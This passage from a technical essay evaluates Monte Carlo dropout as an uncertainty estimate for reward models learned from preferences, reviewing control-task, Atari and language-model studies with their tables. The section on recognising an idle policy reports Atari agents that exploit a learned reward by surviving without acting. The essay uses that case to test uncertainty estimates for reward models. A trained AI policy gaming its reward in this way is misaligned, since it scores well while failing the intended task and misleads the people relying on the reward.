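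In all these cases, the spread increases with the size of the contributions that a mask can remove. It measures how much the predicted lead depends on individual features, not how many labels support the prediction or how consistent those labels are. Osband's conclusion about noise is therefore wrong for these models, but he is right that the spread should not be read as ignorance.

His practical worry is also partly justified. Votes and information gain depend on both the size of the contributions and whether they cancel. The estimated information gain is 0.40 nats for the near-tie and 0.13 nats for the pair with the signs changed. A selection loop would therefore favour near-ties between items with large, opposing features, where the teacher's answers are the noisiest. Selection with an exact posterior might choose the same pairs at first, but it would stop choosing them once their labels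 had left little more to learn.

These errors are hard to correct by rescaling the scores. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes mutual-information estimates from dropout as compressed into a fairly narrow range, and suggests that they might be good enough when only the ranking matters. But in the table above, dropout also gets the ranking wrong, placing the 95/5 pair above the unlabelled one.

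### The reply that noise is a separate term

Defenders of dropout can answer that Osband looked for noise in the wrong place. Kendall and Gal set out the standard version in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Their regression network has two outputs for an input $x$, a prediction $f(x)$ and a noise variance $s^2(x)$. For an observed value $y$, the loss is

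$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2s^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log s^2(x).$$

Raising $s^2$ makes a large error cheaper but increases the second term, so the network learns to predict high noise only where errors persist. After training, they run the network under $M$ dropout masks and add two variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m s_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

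The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) also states that the dropout band covers only model uncertainty, and that one has to add the data noise before checking how many test observations fall inside it.

This decomposition is formally correct. The masks produce different predictions $f_m$, not different noisy observations, so their spread isn't an estimate of the noise. The reply rebuts the claim that dropout measures risk, but it doesn't establish that the first term measures ignorance, because subtracting the noise leaves whatever spread the masks produce. The textbook itself warns that dropout masks don't explore the weights well enough to represent the posterior.

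Gal and colleagues tested the separation on their straight-line data, whose noise had a known standard deviation of 1. As the dataset grew, the estimated noise approached 1, the uncertainty from dropout fell and the combined uncertainty levelled off. This is the desired behaviour, but the network also learned its dropout rates, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed rate would produce it.

### The same split under Bradley–Terry

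In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two options determines both the expected label and its noise. If A's reward exceeds B's by $\Delta$, the entropy of the label is $H(\sigma(\Delta))$. The model has no separate output for noise, so anything that changes $\Delta$ also changes the noise estimate.

For the 95/5 pair, half the masks predict a 95 per cent chance for A and half predict 50 per cent, so the average noise estimate is $(0.20 + 0.69)/2$, or about 0.45 nats. That is more than twice the noise in the teacher's actual answers. Dropout adds 0.14 nats of supposed ignorance, which brings the total to 0.59 nats. The correct total is about 0.20. The entropy formula divides the total correctly, but both parts are wrong because the sampled reward functions are wrong.

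One could add a noise output anyway. For classification, Kendall and Gal add Gaussian noise with a learned variance to the scores before the softmax. *RewardUQ* lists several studies whose reward models similarly predict a mean and a variance for each reward to capture aleatoric uncertainty. It groups Monte Carlo dropout with the ensembles, as a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty with little compute.

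In a preference model, however, labels can't easily separate this extra noise from the lead. Suppose the teacher prefers A 70 per cent of the time. A lead of 0.85 with no extra noise predicts that share, and so does a lead of about 1.4 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. More labels for this pair alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Regression is easier because repeated measurements show the scatter as well as the average, whereas repeated two-way choices give only a proportion.

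Comparing more items can help because leads must add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2, and a model that fits a separate noise level to each pair may not satisfy all three leads. But this requires overlapping comparisons and a restriction on how the noise varies. A learned noise term also leaves the unlabelled pair's spread at zero, because there are no labels to change that pair's weight.

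### Items between clusters of data

Ignorance should be greatest where there is little data, including in gaps inside the range of the training set. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that dropout networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units can't represent this greater uncertainty in the gaps when dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs.

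The earlier variance formula gives a short proof. For a single input $x$, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k m_k^2\,\phi_k(x)^2.$$

Each $\phi_k(x)$ is the output of a rectified linear unit, so it is never negative. Along any straight line, it is either constant or zero on one side of a point and rises linearly away from it on the other. Its square is therefore convex, meaning that the value at the midpoint of any segment is never above the average of the values at the two ends. A sum of convex functions is also convex.

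Suppose a small scoring network sits on top of a frozen language model, and the model's internal representations of the training responses form two clusters. If the variance of the score is 1 in both clusters, it is at most 1 everywhere on the straight line between them. This holds for any trained weights and any dropout rate, so better optimisation can't remove this limit. Foong and colleagues also provide evidence that exact inference in the same networks does give extra uncertainty between clusters, so the limit comes from the approximation.

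The proof applies to raw scores but not to comparisons, because the difference $\phi_k(A) - \phi_k(B)$ can be negative, so its square need not be convex. For instance, suppose two hidden units have outputs $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$, weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5. If B stays at (0, 1) while A moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the variance of the reward difference is 1 at each end and 2 halfway between. A comparison can therefore look more uncertain in a gap, but this depends only on the positions of the units. Adding or removing data in the gap changes the variance only if it changes the weights.

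Foong and colleagues proved that deeper networks, which are more flexible, have dropout distributions with suitable uncertainty, but found that training often failed to reach one and that similar faults persisted. Djupskås and colleagues found a nearly constant spread across a gap in their data, which fits this pattern.

### What carries over to deep reward models

If dropout acts only on the last layer, as in the preference models of Brown and colleagues and of Shin and colleagues, the variance formula is exact after training has fixed the features and weights. The spread of a reward difference then depends on the sizes of the last layer's contributions, however many layers lie below. Training can still change the features so that these sizes happen to be small for familiar pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. An unlabelled difference also usually affects features that other comparisons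 have trained, so it produces at least some spread.

With dropout in several layers, a network can also learn to cancel the effect of the masks near its training data. For example, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) fitted networks to 20 noisy points, with a gap between 0.6 and 0.8 on the input axis. Small random shifts to the inputs of the sine functions that generated the data could change an output by up to about 0.5, but dropout's uncertainty fell almost to zero in the regions with data. The average prediction at 0.75, inside the gap, was far outside the range of the observations.

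The same paper discusses an online demonstration by Gal in which dropout predicted the average of widely scattered values with little uncertainty. Osband and his co-authors found this unsatisfactory, but it is evidence against the idea that dropout measures noise, because a measure of noise would have been large there. They acknowledged that an exact posterior with a constant noise level could behave the same way. They were more concerned that, in a large network trained to convergence, every dropout sample might pass through every data point, including outliers. A reward model could then reproduce a teacher's mistaken label under every dropout mask.

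This seems to contradict Osband's complaint that dropout never concentrates, but both problems can occur because the spread depends heavily on network size. In Verdoja and Kyrki's linear network with a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 21 per cent of the estimate with 5 units and 2 per cent with 500, whatever the number of observations. The spread can be small after very few labels in a flexible network, and may still be wide after thousands in a small one.

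*Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli, Brunskill and Anandkumar, 2018) used a dropout rate of 0.5 to reduce the risk of collapse. The agent still did worse than ordinary value learning on four Atari games, and sometimes worse than random play. This suggests that its uncertainty was a poor guide to exploration, but the scores don't show whether the spread was too small, too large or in the wrong places.

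The best evidence in dropout's favour comes from Kendall and Gal's experiments on estimating depth from photographs. As they increased the training set from a quarter to a half to all of a dataset, the dropout part of the uncertainty fell while the predicted noise stayed roughly constant. On photographs from a different dataset, only the dropout part rose. Deep dropout networks can therefore separate ignorance from noise to a useful degree when each new example shows the network something new. Fellaji and colleagues found that mutual information in image classifiers also usually fell with more data, though less reliably on harder images.

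Comparisons from a teacher provide far less information for estimating the noise separately than these datasets do, because each comparison contains a single two-way choice, whereas a photograph's depth map contains thousands of numerical measurements. A selection loop is also designed to return to similar pairs, which is where the one-feature model and the near-tie fail.

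## Results in control tasks and games

Simulated robots and video games have a built-in score, so researchers can hide it, learn a reward function from comparisons, train a policy on that function, and evaluate the policy with the hidden score. Shin and colleagues did this with recorded behaviour from control tasks, and Brown and colleagues did it with Atari games. Dropout usually did worse than the alternatives in both studies, although it had the best result in one Atari game. Some of its poor results have explanations other than bad uncertainty estimates.

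### How the offline study worked

Shin and colleagues trained both the reward model and the policy offline, from fixed recordings and without further interaction with the environment. The recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets. In the Maze2D tasks, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots. The Flow Merge task is to direct traffic at a motorway junction, and in Kitchen a robot arm moves objects such as a kettle and a microwave door.

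The labels came from an oracle, a simulated teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher true return. The learned reward function then scored every recorded step, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trained a policy on the scored recordings. AWR imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by more reward than expected.

The study compared random query selection with four methods that used disagreement or information gain, each calculated from either an ensemble of seven networks or 30 dropout passes through one network. Each network had five hidden layers, and dropout acted only on the last layer, which had 32 inputs. The paper gives neither the dropout rate nor the weight decay, so readers can't check whether these values fit the Bayesian derivation. The reward models learned from a total of 10 comparisons in the small maze (Umaze), 15 in the larger one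 (Medium) and 200 in HalfCheetah.

Oracle labels probably make the disagreement rule look more effective than it would be with human labels. The rule often selects near-ties, which a person would label almost at random but an oracle labels perfectly. Lee and colleagues found that two preference-learning methods that did fairly well with correct labels often did poorly when the simulated teacher made mistakes. Using an oracle also means assuming that the built-in reward describes what people want. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found that their hand-written rewards for drone stunts agreed with human judgement only 60.7 per cent of the time.

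### Scores on sixteen datasets

In the table below, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. Each score is the average of three training runs.

| Dataset | Random queries | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
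| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | 52.6 | 44.4 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 96.1 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 110.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 79.6 | 48.5 | 65.4 | 105.0 | 158.8 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay | 98.8 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 102.2 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 103.0 | 100.7 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert | 111.4 | 86.0 | 113.9 | 91.0 | 112.8 |
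| HalfCheetah-Expert | 104.3 | 86.0 | 129.3 | 176.4 | 124.6 |
| Hopper-Random | 81.9 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 86.7 | 64.7 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 97.8 | 94.6 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 103.5 |
| Hopper-Medium | 90.4 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Hopper-Expert | 69.0 | 94.0 | 100.4 | 93.2 | 122.4 |
| Kitchen-Mixed | 110.0 | 110.0 | 90.0 | 120.0 | 96.7 |
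| Kitchen-Partial | 91.2 | 126.5 | 97.1 | 111.8 | 117.6 |

Dropout disagreement beat random queries on four datasets, tied on one and lost on eleven. Dropout information gain won on six and lost on ten. Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on fourteen datasets and beat dropout disagreement on thirteen. The average scores across all sixteen datasets were 87 for dropout disagreement, 92 for random queries and 103 for ensemble disagreement.

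The first five rows are the study's main tasks and deserve the most weight. Before testing any reward model, Shin and colleagues replaced every true reward with zero or with a constant. On most datasets the policy did about as well as before, because AWR copies the recorded actions when all rewards are zero, which is enough when the recordings are good. On Hopper-Medium, the policy scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. For the main tasks, the researchers chose the five datasets where performance fell most without the true rewards. Dropout disagreement beat random queries on only one of these, Maze2D-Umaze, and dropout information gain did not beat random queries on any.

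Ensemble disagreement outperformed random queries on four of the five main tasks, not on all five as the paper's discussion states. In the paper's table, ensemble disagreement scored 89.0 on Flow Merge and random queries scored 110.1. An earlier version of the study, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), contains the same claim and the same scores.

The percentage scale also makes some gaps look larger than they are. On Kitchen-Complete, the true reward led to a return of only about 0.3, so the 56.5-point gap between the two disagreement methods is a difference of roughly 0.17 in return.

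A more serious problem is that the study did not train a dropout network on randomly chosen comparisons, so the dropout columns combine the effect of query choice with the effect of dropout on the learned reward. A network that loses some of its last-layer features at every training step may learn a worse reward from ten comparisons, even if the comparisons are well chosen.

Zhou and Biyik got a better result from dropout, with queries chosen by information gain doing at least as well as random ones. Their noisy simulated teacher, larger number of masks and full retraining after every query could each explain the difference.

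### What happens with a different average

The paper also reports interquartile means for every dataset except Flow Merge. With three runs, this statistic gives the middle run two-thirds of the weight and the other two one-sixth each. On this measure, ensemble disagreement beat random queries on all 15 datasets and dropout disagreement beat them on five, so the overall pattern is the same.

Results for individual datasets are less stable. On Maze2D-Umaze, the one main task where dropout disagreement had beaten random queries, it now scored lower, 81.7 to 89.5. On Kitchen-Complete, it had trailed by 31 points but now led 82.6 to 75.2. On Maze2D-Medium, dropout disagreement rose from 52.6 to 77.7 and random queries rose from 71.6 to 90.6, which suggests that one very bad run had pulled down each average.

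If both statistics use the same runs and the same scale, the middle run's return equals twice the interquartile mean minus the ordinary mean. On Maze2D-Medium this gives about 103 for dropout disagreement and 110 for random queries, so both middle runs would have matched the true reward. These estimates are rough, because the same calculation implies a negative return for one run on Kitchen-Complete, where returns cannot fall below zero. The two sets of results therefore probably use slightly different scales.

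### Better rankings but worse policies

Shin and colleagues also measured how often each reward model correctly ranked pairs of segments not seen in training. By this measure, dropout disagreement did better than random queries on all the main tasks. The table gives accuracy after ten rounds of queries, except for Umaze, where it gives accuracy after five, as with the policy score.

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, dropout disagreement | Policy score, random | Policy score, dropout disagreement |
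|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 0.818 | 0.874 | 78.2 | 88.0 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 0.686 | 0.795 | 71.6 | 52.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.873 | 0.927 | 96.1 | 84.4 |
| Flow Merge | 0.841 | 0.884 | 110.1 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.978 | 0.990 | 79.6 | 48.5 |

On four of the five tasks, the reward model that ranked segments more accurately produced the worse policy. In Kitchen, dropout disagreement had the highest accuracy of the five methods and the lowest policy score.

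A reward model with higher accuracy can produce a worse policy because accuracy counts every pair equally, while a policy depends mostly on where the reward is highest. Suppose a ball can move to ten places in a maze, and the true reward falls with distance from the goal. One reward model ranks nine of the places correctly but puts the farthest one first. It gets 36 of the 45 possible pairs right (80 per cent) but sends the ball to the worst place. Another model puts the goal first but orders the other nine places at random. It gets only about 27 pairs right (60 per cent) but sends the ball to the goal.

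The scale of the reward also affects the policy. AWR weights each recorded action by $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$, where the advantage is how much more reward followed the action than expected, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets 7.4 times the weight of an action with an advantage of −1. If a reward model's scores are all ten times smaller, this ratio drops to 1.2, so the two actions get nearly equal weight. The reward model's accuracy stays the same, because dividing every score by ten doesn't change the rankings.

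High accuracy on segments is also weak evidence that the reward at each step is correct. A model can predict a segment's total reward correctly while assigning it to the wrong steps, and the policy learns from the rewards at individual steps. Shin and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the larger maze, where the destination matters more than the path but the teacher compares paths.

Chance could also explain part of the mismatch, since one failed policy can lower an average of three without affecting the reward model's accuracy. The paper doesn't test any of these explanations. One could test them by checking where each learned reward is highest, then training new policies after rescaling the rewards to a common range.

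In these tasks, reward models trained with dropout on the queries it selected ranked the recorded behaviour more accurately than models trained on random queries. This weakens the claim that dropout chooses uninformative queries but doesn't refute it. No dropout network was trained on random queries, so the improvement could also come from dropout reducing overfitting, as it usually does.

### A second policy learner

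Shin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the long-run value of each action and keeps the estimates low for actions missing from the recordings. They concluded that dropout performed better than ensembles with CQL.

Results on individual tasks are more mixed. Dropout disagreement scored higher than ensemble disagreement on Maze2D-Umaze (102.3 versus 54.8) and Hopper (35.9 versus 28.7). On Maze2D-Medium, however, dropout disagreement scored only 1.6, while ensemble disagreement scored 33.1 and ensemble information gain scored 115.4.

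Switching from AWR to CQL lowered the score for ensemble disagreement on Maze2D-Umaze from 93.5 to 54.8, a bigger change than most of the gaps between query methods. The researchers suggest that the query method may interact with the policy learner in complex ways. If so, a ranking of uncertainty methods obtained with one policy learner may not hold for another. Dropout's advantage on Hopper appears with AWR as well as CQL. In the same comparison, dropout with AWR scored 87.6 and 90.6 on an unspecified Hopper dataset, against 77.5 and 72.8 for the ensembles.

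The mask-count test and a matching test with ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 networks add little. Every setting scored between 1,024 and 1,129 on Hopper-Medium, where a constant reward scored 1,193. Because a policy can learn this task without any reward information, the task is poorly suited to measuring the effect of better uncertainty estimates.

### Labels from six people

In a small study, six human teachers each labelled 100 random pairs from Maze2D-Medium. The researchers collected these answers in advance because they couldn't retrain an ensemble quickly enough between questions. Each method then learned from 15 of one teacher's answers, chosen either at random or by one of the four active rules. The scores below are raw returns, and the true reward gives 134.6.

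| Method | Average over six people | All 600 answers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 119.8 | 122.5 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 117.3 | 122.6 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 116.8 | 103.6 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 105.8 | 106.2 |
| Dropout, information gain | 109.6 | 106.9 |

Dropout disagreement and dropout information gain both did worse than random queries for all six people. If a method were as good as random queries, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing worse for all six.

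Ensemble disagreement beat random queries for only two people, in one case by 0.01. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool, since a rule for finding informative pairs can't help much when there are only 100 to choose from. The pool's size explains why active selection brought no benefit, but not why dropout did worse than random queries, which came from the same pool.

One possible reason is that dropout tended to select near-ties, which these teachers, unlike the oracle, may have answered inconsistently. Ensemble disagreement also tends to select close pairs, but it was affected much less. Another possibility is that training with dropout gives a poor reward function when there are only 15 labels. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is the best evidence that dropout did worse than random queries, because the result was the same for six separate sets of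 labels.

### What three runs can show

The paper's main results are averages over three runs, and it does not report how much the runs varied. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 20 points. The difference between two three-run averages then has a standard error of about 16 points, and a gap must be about 45 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a standard t-test. The largest gap between dropout disagreement and random queries on any dataset is 35 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the 19-point gap on Maze2D-Medium would require nearly 20 runs of each method.

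A test based only on the order of the results is no more useful. Six runs can be divided between the two methods, three to each, in 20 ways. Even if all three dropout runs scored below all three random runs, or all above them, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in ten.

Three runs are also too few to estimate how often a method fails completely. A method that fails in one run out of five has a 51 per cent chance of not failing in any of the three, and a single failure sharply lowers its average.

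Combining the datasets gives stronger evidence. If dropout disagreement and random queries were equally good, dropout would win four or fewer of the 15 untied comparisons about 6 per cent of the time. If dropout and ensemble disagreement were equally good, dropout would win three or fewer of 16 about 1 per cent of the time. Ensemble disagreement's fourteen wins over random queries would occur by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time. These figures treat the datasets as independent, but many share the same robot and all share the same policy learner, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. With AWR, there is good evidence that ensembles beat dropout, but only suggestive evidence that dropout does worse than random queries.

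Experiments in this field still commonly use three runs. Merk and colleagues, who estimated uncertainty with an ensemble, used three runs to test each part of their method on a simulated walking robot. The standard deviations ranged from 9 to 66 points, and adding the last part changed the average from 829 to 815, well within that variation. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is unreliable because the true value could plausibly be half or six times the estimate. Lee and colleagues used ten runs per setting and reported 95 per cent confidence intervals, which makes small differences much easier to judge.

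### Five Atari games

Brown and colleagues gave each method 12 demonstrations of mediocre play, ranked by their true scores, which makes 66 comparisons. The experiment involved no query selection, so it tests the learned rewards directly. They trained a policy on each learned reward and recorded its average game score over 30 plays. Their method, Bayesian REX, has two scores per game because they trained one policy on the average of the sampled reward functions and another on the most probable one. The paper is inconsistent about which score belongs to which policy, so the table lists the lower score first.

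| Game | Best demonstration | Single network without dropout | Bayesian REX | Ensemble of five | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 and 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 and 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 135 and 488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 606 and 735 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 961 and 1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

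In Beam Rider, a shooting game, dropout had the highest score by a wide margin. In Breakout and Enduro, it beat the best demonstration but did worse than every other method. In Seaquest, dropout and the ensemble both scored zero. In Space Invaders, dropout did worse than the best demonstration.

In Beam Rider, dropout's lead over the better Bayesian REX policy is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the 30 plays. But the plays all came from one trained policy, so they don't show whether a second training run would do as well. For the same reason, dropout's failures in the other games might not recur in a second run.

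The comparison also puts dropout at a disadvantage, because only Bayesian REX trained its features partly on extra tasks that need no preference labels. These included predicting which action the player took between two successive frames and how much time separates two frames. However, when Brown and colleagues trained Bayesian REX on the rankings alone, it scored at least 390 in Breakout, 473 in Enduro, 671 in Seaquest and 1,396 in Space Invaders, all far above dropout. In Beam Rider it scored at most 4,276, which widened dropout's lead.

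The missing tasks therefore don't explain dropout's poor results, but the training examples might. The dropout network learned from full-length demonstrations with the same 66 preferences. In every game except Enduro, Bayesian REX learned its features from 60,000 pairs of short clips cut from those demonstrations. The short clips may have helped its network learn which moments in a game earn reward.

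### Recognising an idle policy

A policy's score depends on the reward function it was trained on and is weak evidence about the spread of predictions across dropout masks. Brown and colleagues tested the spread separately by predicting the returns of policies they had already trained. They used the 5th percentile of each policy's predicted return as a cautious estimate. If the uncertainty estimate is useful, this percentile should be very low for a policy that exploits the reward model.

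The test case was a policy that never acts and scores zero in every game. In some games it survives for a very long time, so a reward function that gives a small reward for each step can rate it very highly. The table compares the cautious estimate for this policy with the one for the best of four partly trained policies.

| Game | Dropout, trained policy | Dropout, idle policy | Bayesian REX, trained policy | Bayesian REX, idle policy |
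|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 11.0 | −3,385.7 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 3,912.4 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 422.3 | 849.8 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 214.2 | 10,478.5 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 15.6 | −8.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

Dropout ranked the idle policy below the trained one in only two of the five games, Beam Rider and Space Invaders. Bayesian REX did so in four and the ensemble in all five. The Breakout figures aren't strictly comparable, because the idle run lasted 99,994 steps in the dropout test and 7,000 in the Bayesian REX test. But even scaled down to 7,000 steps, dropout's estimate for the idle run is about 274, nearly ten times the value for the trained policy.

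Dropout's cautious estimates ranked the four partly trained policies correctly in every game, while the ensemble's did so only in Space Invaders. This result is less impressive because the better policies usually also played for longer. In Beam Rider, the average game lasted from 1,373 steps for the weakest policy to 2,965 for the strongest, so counting steps would give the same order. In Breakout, the dropout model predicted a reward of about 0.055 per step for the best trained policy and 0.061 for the idle one, which suggests that it was mostly rewarding survival.

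With dropout on the last layer, a mask can make an idle run's return negative only if some features already lower that return. If nearly every feature adds to the return, removing some of them makes it smaller but leaves it positive, and over 100,000 steps it can still be very large. The MCMC samples in Bayesian REX can reverse the sign of a weight, so they can include reward functions that penalise idling. Dropout's inability to reverse signs explains how it could miss the idle policy in Breakout and Seaquest, although Brown and colleagues did not examine the signs of the features.

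They link dropout's failures to Osband's argument about concentration and conclude that it "appears to work sometimes in practice". But Bayesian REX also failed in Seaquest, and more data fixed it. Adding one idle run, ranked below the other demonstrations, lowered its cautious estimate for the idle policy from 842.5 to −578.2. They did not try this with dropout. The same remedy might well work there, because the extra comparisons would push dropout's trained weights against idling, but someone would first have to notice the idle policy and think to include it.

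## Results in reward models for language models

Language tasks have no built-in score, so researchers test a reward model on held-out preference labels, or ask another language model to judge responses from a policy trained with the reward model. Few researchers use dropout in this setting. The survey in *RewardUQ* lists only two studies that do, one for choosing which comparisons to collect and one for weighting comparisons that already have labels. The first study and *RewardUQ*'s own tests have no separate reward model and instead apply dropout to a language model whose token probabilities imply a reward.

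### The reward implied by a preference-tuned model

When researchers tune a language model with a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving away from a reference model, the version they started from. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\gamma\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

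$$r(x,y) = \gamma \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log Z(x).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\gamma \log Z(x)$ cancels in the loss. The implicit reward for a response is $\gamma$ times the log-ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and training makes one response 148 times more likely and another 148 times less likely. Their log-ratios are then about 5 and −5, their rewards differ by about 1, and the predicted preference for the first is about 73 per cent.

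To sample this reward, one puts a dropout layer just before the output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a probability for every possible next token. Each mask $z$ changes those probabilities and therefore the probability of the whole response:

$$r_z(x,y) = \gamma \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x; z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log Z_z(x).$$

The exact variance formula for last-layer dropout doesn't apply here, because a softmax follows the masked layer and makes the reward nonlinear in the mask.

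### Does the constant cancel?

Like the arbitrary offset in an ordinary reward model, the constant cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards under the same mask, but not in the spread of a single response's reward across masks. Computing $Z_z(x)$ is impractical because it requires summing over every possible response, so the term is usually left out. Leaving it out fixes the offset by convention, because the probabilities add up to 1 under every mask, but the two rewards can still rise and fall together from mask to mask.

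For example, a mask might remove part of the representation that supports fluent text. Both responses then become less likely, and the lost probability goes to gibberish. Suppose the log-ratios of two responses are −2 and −4 under one mask and −12 and −14 under another. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first response leads by 0.2 under both masks, so the predicted preference for it is 55 per cent under both. But each response's reward falls by 1 from the first mask to the second.

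*RewardUQ* measures the spread of each response's reward separately. It gives each reward an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean, then uses the ends of the two intervals to bound the difference between the rewards. In the example, the resulting preference probability ranges from 7 to 95 per cent, although every dropout mask gives 55 per cent.

### Choosing prompts and responses with dropout

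Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, used dropout to decide which comparisons to collect for DPO. They later revised the work for a 2025 conference. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 96 prompts and sample several responses to each from the current model and from the reference model.
2. Run the current model under several masks, and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of each token's log-probability.
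3. Compute upper and lower bounds on the log-probability of each response, $\sum_i (\mu_i + 4s_i)$ and $\sum_i (\mu_i - 4s_i)$.
4. Convert these into upper and lower bounds, $\overline{B}$ and $\underline{B}$, on the probability that the response beats a random one from the reference model.
5. Keep the 32 prompts with the largest value of
$$\alpha(x) = \max_y \overline{B}(x,y) - \max_y \underline{B}(x,y).$$
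6. For each of these prompts, compare the response that has the highest upper bound with a random response from the reference model, and train on the label.

Because $\alpha$ uses the two maxima, labels go to prompts where the quality of the best response is uncertain. If one response has bounds of 0.5 and 0.9 and another has bounds of 0.05 and 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.4. The second response doesn't affect $\alpha$, because even at its upper bound it would be worse than the first.

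Mehta and colleagues prove that a related algorithm finds a good policy, with a worst-case error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of queries. But the proof is for kernel regression, which has an exact formula for its uncertainty. The proof also requires bounds that contain the true value, which nobody has shown for these dropout bounds, and variances that shrink as queries accumulate, which fixed-rate dropout doesn't guarantee.

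The bounds also grow too quickly with length. Step 3 adds up standard deviations, which is correct only if every token's error moves in the same direction under each mask. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum is 10, whereas the standard deviation of the total would be 1 if the errors were independent. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an even contest would have bounds of 2 and 98 per cent instead of 40 and 60. The real correlation is somewhere in between, but the rule probably favours prompts that lead to long responses.

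### Gains over uniform selection

Mehta and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. One contains conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and another contains Reddit posts with replies. They built the other two from 28,000 requests for haikus and 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They tested eight pairings of model and dataset, using GPT-2, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, at a dropout rate of 0.05. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged how often the tuned model's responses beat those of the reference model.

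The active method did better than uniform selection of prompts and responses, especially late in training. Mehta and colleagues report that it can improve performance by more than 13 per cent over the baselines. They also describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they couldn't run many random seeds.

On *Jeopardy!*, Mehta and colleagues looked at whether a model would learn to abstain when it didn't know the answer. The labels ranked a correct answer above an empty one and an empty one above a wrong one. The active method learned to do this more often than uniform selection, but both rarely abstained. Neither learned to answer more questions correctly. Mehta and colleagues had expected this, since learning trivia about one subject helps little with another.

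Both methods started from the same model, already trained with dropout, which makes the comparison fairer than the one by Shin and colleagues, where only the active methods used dropout networks. However, the active method also chose responses differently, comparing a promising one with an ordinary one, while the baseline picked both at random. Better responses could explain some of the gain even if the uncertainty estimates were useless.

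No experiment keeps the selection rule and replaces dropout with another estimator, which would separate these effects. In a test with existing labelled comparisons, Mehta and colleagues compared a similar rule with one that picked the prompts whose log-probabilities varied most across dropout masks. The first rule did better, but both used dropout, so this is evidence about the rule. They also tried epistemic networks, which add a small module for sampling uncertainty, and report, without giving figures, that these performed about as well as dropout in initial studies. They chose dropout because it needed less memory.

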